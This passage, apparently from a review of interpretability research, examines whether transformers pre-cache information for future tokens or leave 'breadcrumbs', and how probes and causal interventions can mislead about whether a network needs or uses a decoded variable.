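A two-layer transformer can do this easily if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, although no position needs that sine for its own answer. Networks with ordinary training did so, and a linear probe found the sine after the first layer. Their errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. At $p=0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$, so the network had learned to compute each sine even though it would use it only about one time in ten.

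In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 64-token passages and got a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Context therefore lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network achieved 94 per cent of that reduction. The short passages limited how far ahead any preparation could help.

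Myopic training reduced performance more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both kinds of training started from finished models, whose weights already contained whatever ordinary training had put there. The LessWrong post describes earlier, informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The reduction was minimal for the smallest model and grew with size, but the post gives no figures.

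The limits of a myopic network are clearer in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary network did better, but the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. The ordinary network had apparently learned to use the extra positions for intermediate calculations. Myopic training does not encourage these calculations, since predicting another zero doesn't require them.

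### Two majority tasks

Rofin and colleagues added a second ablation, untied training, which uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it. Nothing the network learns for later positions can then carry over to earlier ones through shared weights. They tried both ablations on two small tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten answers.

Suppose the random tokens are B A C B A C B B A B. In the Majority task, every answer is the most common token, B. In Conditioned Majority, every answer is the token that most often comes right after an A, which is C, since C follows A twice and B follows it once. The natural solution to Conditioned Majority takes two layers of attention. The first marks every token that comes right after an A, and the second counts the marked tokens.

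Neither the running count nor the mark helps to predict the random tokens. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the first answer.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic networks can solve Majority because a single layer can count the tokens when the network has to output the answer. In Conditioned Majority, marking a position does not reduce the loss at that position, so the first layer can learn to do it only from errors at later positions. During the random tokens, linear probes for both features were least accurate in the networks that were both myopic and untied. Restoring either the pre-cached or the shared signal improved the probes' accuracy.

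The influence measure gave less clear results. In Majority, the shared part dominated during the random tokens, as expected. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part built the mark in untied networks, but the ordinary networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks learned a shortcut. So the measure doesn't always give a clear answer, even in a two-layer network on a task designed to need pre-caching.

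### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

For Othello, they trained a six-layer network on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to predict the contents of each square. They counted a disc as useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. The probes were less accurate on squares with useless discs, and the gap grew in later layers. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total influence of each part of the gradient.

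| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct influence on useless squares is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive, which explains why a probe can still find these squares. Rofin and colleagues see the missing direct influence as the reason networks tend to group boards by the moves they allow.

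At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared part supplies almost nine tenths of the total influence for useless squares and the pre-cached part about a quarter, while the direct part is slightly negative. The network therefore seems to represent these squares mainly because the same weights are needed to represent them in positions where they do matter, and less because it is preparing for later moves. However, the intervals are wide and come from one training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move.

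The test for useless squares is also flawed because it changes only one disc at a time. Suppose a move to H3 would trap a disc on G3 and another on H4. If the disc on G3 changes colour, the move is still legal because of H4, and vice versa. Both squares can therefore count as useless, although a network needs information about at least one of them to predict that the move is legal. Some of the "useless" squares are interchangeable, so the true difference between needed and unneeded squares may be larger than measured.

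Myopic training made the board much harder to decode. The myopic Othello network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, so its poorer board representation could be either a cause or a result of its worse predictions.

### Children's stories

In the next experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer networks on short, simple stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This means the ordinary networks gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 8 per cent, and the myopic networks less than 4 per cent.

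The myopic networks still learned syntax. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on myopic and ordinary networks. In all four layers of the ordinary networks, direct influence on these features was larger than pre-cached influence. This is expected, because a word's part of speech helps to predict the very next word.

One feature, how far into the story a token was, behaved differently. The networks saw only 64-token excerpts, so they had to judge this from the content. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence and appeared only partway through training. This feature alone can't account for the whole difference in loss, and the study doesn't identify what else the myopic networks lacked.

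The gap of 0.76 is also far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a much bigger network. The gap evidently depends on more than network size. The story networks had four layers and trained for only 1,000 steps, and the two studies used different text.

### An estimate for Gemma 2

For large models, Rofin and colleagues derived an approximation that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature $w$ at position $i$ and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities for each following token $j$ change. This change, $d_j$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the feature. The ratio of later effects to the immediate effect is

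$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ suggests that the pre-cached signal supports the feature, and a low $Q$ suggests that the direct signal does. The derivation assumes that the model predicts its training data perfectly and that removing the feature is a small change. Even if both assumptions hold, $Q$ describes only the signal close to the finished model, which may differ from the signal that built the feature early in training.

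The researchers calculated $Q$ for 14,565 latents of a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, using about ten tokens of text after each latent's strongest activation. Latents for code, mathematics and text structure were more likely than others to have a very high or very low $Q$. The highest, about 13,700, was for a latent for class and method definitions in programs, and the lowest, 0.002, was for one for web-page code that refers to scripts and style sheets. Strengthening latents with a high $Q$ made the model write more code and punctuation.

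Rofin and colleagues suggest that parsing code requires the kind of step-by-step structure that pre-caching supports. Some of the extreme values may have a simpler cause, which is that many tokens in code are almost certain, such as a bracket that has to come next. Removing a latent just before such a token changes the next prediction very little, so the denominator of $Q$ is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

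They then used $Q$ to test the two explanations of look-ahead. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's activations, and checked which latents these maps relied on. If look-ahead came mainly from pre-caching, the maps should rely on latents with a high $Q$. The correlation between a latent's $Q$ and its contribution was negative at every distance, so features that mostly serve the next token contributed more. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what a linear map can read, but a pre-cached feature might help in ways such a map would miss. For example, a feature that records that the text is inside a function definition makes many later tokens easier to predict without determining any particular one.

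Another measurement by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In Pythia-410M, the gradient from each position's own error was larger throughout training than the gradient from later errors.

### What preparation costs, and what counts as planning

A network that must use the same activations to predict the next token and to store information for later ones might predict the next token less well. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by giving the network two slots per token, one for storage and one for prediction. This lowered the loss relative to a standard transformer at every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the reduction grew from 0.042 to 0.068.

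Much of that advantage comes from the extra computation in the second slot. When Monea and colleagues kept the second slot but made it do both jobs, the loss also fell. Separating the jobs lowered it by only about another 0.02 at every size, so the benefit of separation didn't grow. Wu and colleagues got a similar figure for GPT-2. A network that only had to predict the next token, and received its record of the past from an ordinary network, had a loss of 3.26 instead of 3.28. Both results suggest only slight competition between present and future.

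The breadcrumbs explanation doesn't rule out planning, because a plan can help with the next token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Features for the later word were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Because these features help predict the article, even myopic training would reward them.

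Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that decoding the later word isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan. In the larger Qwen models, changing a couplet's rhyme features often changed the final word but didn't make the rest of the line fit the new rhyme any better. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line that ended with that word. Since planning grew with size within the Qwen family, results from small models may understate how much larger ones plan ahead.

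### Which loss a feature is surplus to

A feature can be unnecessary for predicting the next token but necessary for a low loss over the whole sequence. In Conditioned Majority, the mark on a token that follows an A doesn't help predict the token immediately after it, but the two-layer networks that couldn't learn to prepare the mark failed the task. Someone who finds this mark with a probe can call it surplus structure relative to the next token, but not relative to the loss that trained the network. The same is true of the closing fee in the bank-account example and of beliefs that matter only for later tokens. Anyone who claims that a feature is surplus structure therefore has to specify which loss they mean.

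In Othello, a model can minimise its loss over the whole game without representing a disc's colour only if that colour can't affect which moves are legal in the rest of the game. Rofin and colleagues don't separate such discs from those whose colour matters later. If probes could still recover the colours of such discs, preparation for later moves couldn't be the reason the model represents them.

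Shared weights could explain why a network represents a disc that none of its predictions depend on. Such a disc looks much like others that do matter, and a network might need extra machinery to ignore it. Nearly any transformer that predicts the game well might then represent the disc. An objective-forced representation is defined by comparing networks of the same architecture, so the disc would count as forced.

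The influence measure can't show whether a feature is forced, because it traces the feature's origin in only one training run. Myopic training gives more direct evidence, since it shows how much the loss rises without the pre-cached signal. But it blocks everything the network would have learned from that signal, so it can't show how much any single feature reduced the loss.

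## Variables that are encoded though the task does not need them

Networks also carry information they don't use, and probes can detect it. So a variable the task doesn't need isn't necessarily there for a deeper reason, even if finding a forced variable proves little.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes properties its task does not need. They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the time, researchers often took a successful probe for a property such as tense as a sign that the network relied on it. Ravichander and colleagues trained one network on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the three answers. They trained a second network on an equal number of ordinary pairs and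 probed both for tense.

In one type of recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time after past-only training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training; guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The target verbs and nouns differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe can't have memorized them.

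Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the tense probe scored only 63.1 per cent after past-only training and 63.8 per cent after ordinary training, though both scores are above chance.

In a further experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. They call this incidental encoding, and it seems to depend on spare capacity. As they shrank the network's hidden state from 600 units to 10, the network did its own task equally well, but the probe detected the c less reliably.

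This is expected of a recurrent network, because reading a c changes the hidden state and the loss doesn't reward the network for undoing the change. But Ravichander and colleagues didn't run their probes on untrained networks, so their results don't show whether training added anything to the information the input already leaves in the hidden state.

### What training adds and removes

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared image classifiers before and after training. Each image in one data set showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Before any training, a linear probe could decode the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a standard image network. When they trained a network to classify one of the three features, that feature became easier to decode, unless its score was already perfect. The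 other two features, which the task did not need, became harder to decode but stayed above chance.

A useful feature can also become harder to decode during training. When shape and colour both predicted the correct answer perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape was less decodable than before training. A fall in decodability therefore doesn't show that a feature was irrelevant to the task.

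A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much of the representation a variable takes up. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from known features. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could decode which speech sounds were present, but those sounds accounted for a negligible share of the variation in the activations.

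Leftover input is a weaker explanation for an unneeded variable that becomes easier to decode during training.

### A rule fixed before training

In 2026, a researcher posted a study on LessWrong that looked for variables that networks encode without needing them for their task. It started from the strict rule that a probe can recover a feature from the residual stream if and only if the network needs that feature to predict the next token. The study covered seven domains: Othello, Bach's music, city streets, aircraft flights, sequences of permutations, mazes and web server logs. For mazes and web server logs, the researcher published numerical predictions before training the networks.

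This is small-scale work by one author, who says the implementation was very heavily AI-assisted. The networks had between 0.27 million and 13 million parameters.

The maze networks learned to continue paths through eight-by-eight mazes. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so the rule implied that the starting cell should fade from the activations. The researcher predicted that, late in the path, a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. It scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, and the gap of 0.152 before rounding exceeded the predicted limit.

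The researcher then proposed a weaker rule, that attention may copy distinctive items from the input forward whether or not the network needs them, but that the network doesn't compute quantities it doesn't need. The researcher tested both parts on the web logs. The size of the first request in a session, which is an item from the input, had a gap of 0.168, as predicted. But the running count of large responses, which the network would have to add up, had a gap of 0.291, and the prediction was again at most 0.10. The count tends to grow during a session, so a probe could partly infer it from the position in the log, but controlling for position reduced the gap only to 0.220.

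These results contradict both versions of the rule, but they don't show that the networks learned variables that don't help prediction. A visitor who has already fetched several large files may be more likely to fetch another, so the running count could help predict the next token. The starting cell could likewise help a network that hasn't fully solved the maze, because the right path leads away from the start. A perfect predictor wouldn't need the starting cell, but these networks may have been far from perfect. The post doesn't report how often the maze network's steps were legal. For web logs, it reports about the same loss on real and shuffled data, which suggests that the network had learned little from the order of events.

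The author gives the copying idea a roughly 40 per cent chance of passing its next serious test. But some form of it is close to certain, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the final vector almost surely identifies the prompt. It is still unclear which items stay easy to read from that vector.

### Shuffled music and city streets

The study's shuffled-corpus controls are useful whether or not the rule holds. For each domain, the researcher trained networks on the real data, on data with tokens shuffled within each sequence, and on data with tokens shuffled across the whole corpus.

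The networks trained on real Bach pieces chose a plausible next note, defined as one within seven semitones, 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 64 per cent when the training notes were shuffled within pieces and 56 per cent when they were shuffled across the corpus. Order evidently mattered most, though more than half of the chosen notes passed this test without it.

The city networks learned from routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. A probe for the current grid cell beat its untrained baseline by 0.51 to 0.55, but by only 0.01 after shuffling across the corpus. The researcher also copied activations from one route into another and measured how much the network then behaved as if it were on the other route. About 0.74 of the total effect of 0.94 was already present in the token vectors, before the first transformer layer. As with the months, most of this map seems to come from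 which tokens occur near each other, not from tracking a journey, although the probe result alone would suggest that the network had learned to track its location.

### Energy in networks that predict motion

Physics offers cleaner cases of unneeded variables. A pendulum's state consists of its angle $\theta$ and its speed $\omega$. In suitable units, its energy and its state a short time $\Delta t$ later are

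$$E=\tfrac12\omega^2+1-\cos\theta,\qquad \theta'\approx\theta+\omega\,\Delta t,\qquad \omega'\approx\omega-\sin\theta\,\Delta t$$

Without friction, the energy stays constant, but a network that receives $\theta$ and $\omega$ can predict the next state without computing the energy. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained such a network and found that a linear probe could read the energy from its hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00.

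To find out whether the network used the energy, they replaced the activations' component along the probe's direction $\hat u$ with the component from another state, the donor:

$$h'=h+\hat u\,\left(\hat u\cdot h_{\text{donor}}-\hat u\cdot h\right)$$

They then measured the correlation $\tau$ between the change in the network's output and the difference in energy between the two states. For the next-state prediction, $\tau$ was −0.01. They also trained a new output layer on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point, which depends only on its energy. With this layer, the same swap gave a $\tau$ of 0.97.

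The same contrast appeared in other systems. The last row of the table is for Poseidon-B, an existing 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow.

| System | Conserved quantity | $R^2$ of the probe | $\tau$, predicting the next state | $\tau$, predicting the quantity or an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Circuit with a coil and a capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
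| Body under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Orbiting planet | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The results support the claim that a variable can be almost perfectly decodable and have no consistent effect on the output. The claim in the paper's title needs more care because, in most of these tests, the new objective trained only an output layer on top of a frozen network. An output layer trained to output the energy has to get it from the activations, so swapping the energy is expected to change the output.

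The exception is a network that predicted waves. When Liao and Cao trained it to predict the next state, a linear probe recovered the energy with an $R^2$ of only 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on an energy-related target. The objective did shape the representation, but the next-state network doesn't show that energy can be decodable but unused, because the probe could barely recover it.

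The pendulum's energy was probably incidental, like the letter c. A wide hidden layer computes many nonlinear combinations of angle and speed, and a weighted sum of these can approximate the energy. When Liao and Cao forced the information through a two-dimensional layer, the layer kept the state, which the network needed, but the $R^2$ for energy fell to about 0.003.

A $\tau$ near zero could also hide a real effect, because swaps that moved the prediction up in some states and down in others might cancel out in the correlation. Liao and Cao partly address this by reporting that the swap changed the prediction no more than a swap along a random direction did. Swapping 5 or 16 dimensions at once gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the prediction depended on a second copy of the energy.

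Linear momentum behaves differently because it is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network has to output, so swapping it changes the output mechanically. Liao and Cao report a $\tau$ of −1.02 for it, which rises to 0.60 when the network has to output a curved function of momentum instead. A correlation can't be below −1, so the −1.02 must be a mistake or a different measure. The 0.60 is unsurprising, since the new target is a function of momentum.

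### Predicting which networks will fail

The swap test was also informative about behaviour outside the training data. Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task with a shortcut that worked in training but not under new conditions. In all twelve, a probe recovered the variable that the network should have used, with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Six networks had learned the shortcut and scored about 0.14 under the new conditions, while the other six scored about 1.00.

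For each network, the researchers subtracted the swap's effect on its ordinary output from the effect on an output trained to report the variable. This difference correlated at 0.97 with accuracy under the new conditions. That figure overstates the test's precision, because the networks fall into two groups, with differences of about −0.13 and 0.66, and any measure that separated the groups cleanly would have a correlation close to 1. It is unclear whether the test could rank networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. It did separate the networks that failed from those that didn't, which the probe could not do.

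### Training a network on the state itself

Changing the objective of a whole network is a stronger test than adding an output layer. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using a two-by-two-by-two Rubik's Cube, which has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million states. Their transformers read the colours of a scrambled cube and learned to write the shortest list of moves that solves it. The data did not include the cube's colours between moves.

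A network trained only on moves has a reason to track the cube, because the best next move depends on its current state. But the scrambled cube also determines a solution from the start, so a network could in principle plan the whole list at once. The researchers compared this training with two alternatives. One network first learned to predict all 24 colours after each of a series of random moves, and then learned to solve cubes. Another learned to predict the moves and the colours together, with the loss

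$$L=L_{\text{moves}}+L_{\text{colours}}$$

Linear probes recovered the colours more accurately from both of these networks than from the one trained only on moves. For the network with the combined loss, this was largely guaranteed because its training target contained the colours. The other network's result is more interesting because the clearer representation of the cube persisted even though the final stage of training rewarded only correct moves.

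The researchers also edited the activations so that the probes decoded a different cube, equally far from solved but sharing no good next move with the real one. The networks that had learned to predict colours chose a good move for the substituted cube more often than the other networks did. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks rely more on their representation of the cube. The edits may instead have been more accurate on these networks, since they used the probes' directions and the probes worked better there.

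Finally, they trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. The networks that had learned to predict colours improved more, especially on harder cubes. Learning the colours first worked better than learning them alongside the moves, but it also meant extra training on random moves. The study covers one task and one type of model, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as work in progress.

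### What interventions can separate

An intervention can show whether a network uses a variable or only encodes it. It helps much less in deciding whether the training loss required the variable, because a network normally uses required variables too. For example, if playing legally requires representing the board, we should expect edits to Othello-GPT's board representation to succeed, as they did.

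Bayes' rule makes the limit clear. Suppose a researcher has found a variable with a probe and considers three explanations, with these made-up probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that an intervention works | Probability after it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss forces the variable | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| The variable is surplus, but the network uses it | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
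| The variable is incidental and unused | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The intervention nearly rules out incidental encoding, but a forced variable is still 2.5 times as likely as a surplus one, the same ratio as before the experiment.

Models that encode the same variable can also differ in how much they use it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover a word's broader category from all four models studied. In two Llama models, the directions the probes found influenced the predicted words fairly strongly, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little influence.

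### An intervention that finds no effect

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could partly decode depth, the number of brackets open at each point. In the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1.

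The network may still use depth. When the researchers intervened inside the attention mechanism, they found that the decoded directions help determine where attention goes. Their main measure also covers only closing brackets. Because the language has a maximum depth, a perfect predictor needs to know the depth to tell when no further bracket may open. Finding that an erasure has no effect on closing brackets does not test whether the network uses depth for this purpose.

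Incomplete erasure can also produce a null result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes the requirement from earlier work that an intervention should remove all of the information about a property and leave unrelated information alone. If some of the property's information remains, a variable that the network uses may look unused. Damage to unrelated information may make an unused variable look important.

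### An intervention that works for the wrong reason

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied networks that simulate Atari games. Shifting one network's activations further along the probes' directions changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions, but reports no shifts along random directions for comparison, and a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's output. A better test would be to move the ball's encoded position to the left and check whether the network draws the ball further left.

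A swap can even produce exactly the right output through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_3$ both copy the input, $h_2$ is always zero, and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. The output then comes entirely from $h_3$. An input of 1 gives the activations $(1,0,1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5,0,5)$.

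Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds 2 to each of those units, which changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as for the second input. This direction only appears to carry the input to the output. The input changes $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and the output changed here because the swap altered $h_2$, which never varies with the input. Repeating the swap without the part that the output ignores exposes the illusion. That leaves only $h_2$, which is zero for both inputs, so the output stays at 1.

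Methods that search for the best direction to swap also have their own training objectives. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a popular method of this kind, distributed alignment search. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire activation vector. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the vector add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part moves the answer by three units and the whole moves it by one, the rest must move it back by about two.

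The usual version of the method scores a direction higher the more likely it makes the desired answer, so it tends to select directions with exaggerated effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only this objective, so that directions were trained to match the effect of swapping the whole activation vector, most of the exaggeration disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of this full swap, which involves no training.

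Interventions can also create activations that the network never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are possible. Taking one coordinate from each gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. They found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from the natural ones. Many conclusions still hold if later layers ignore the shift, but it is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

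Even a real effect may not reveal what the edited part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depended on its signals. In language models, later layers sometimes partly compensate for a missing attention head within a single run. The measured effect therefore depends on both the removed part and how the rest of the network responds.
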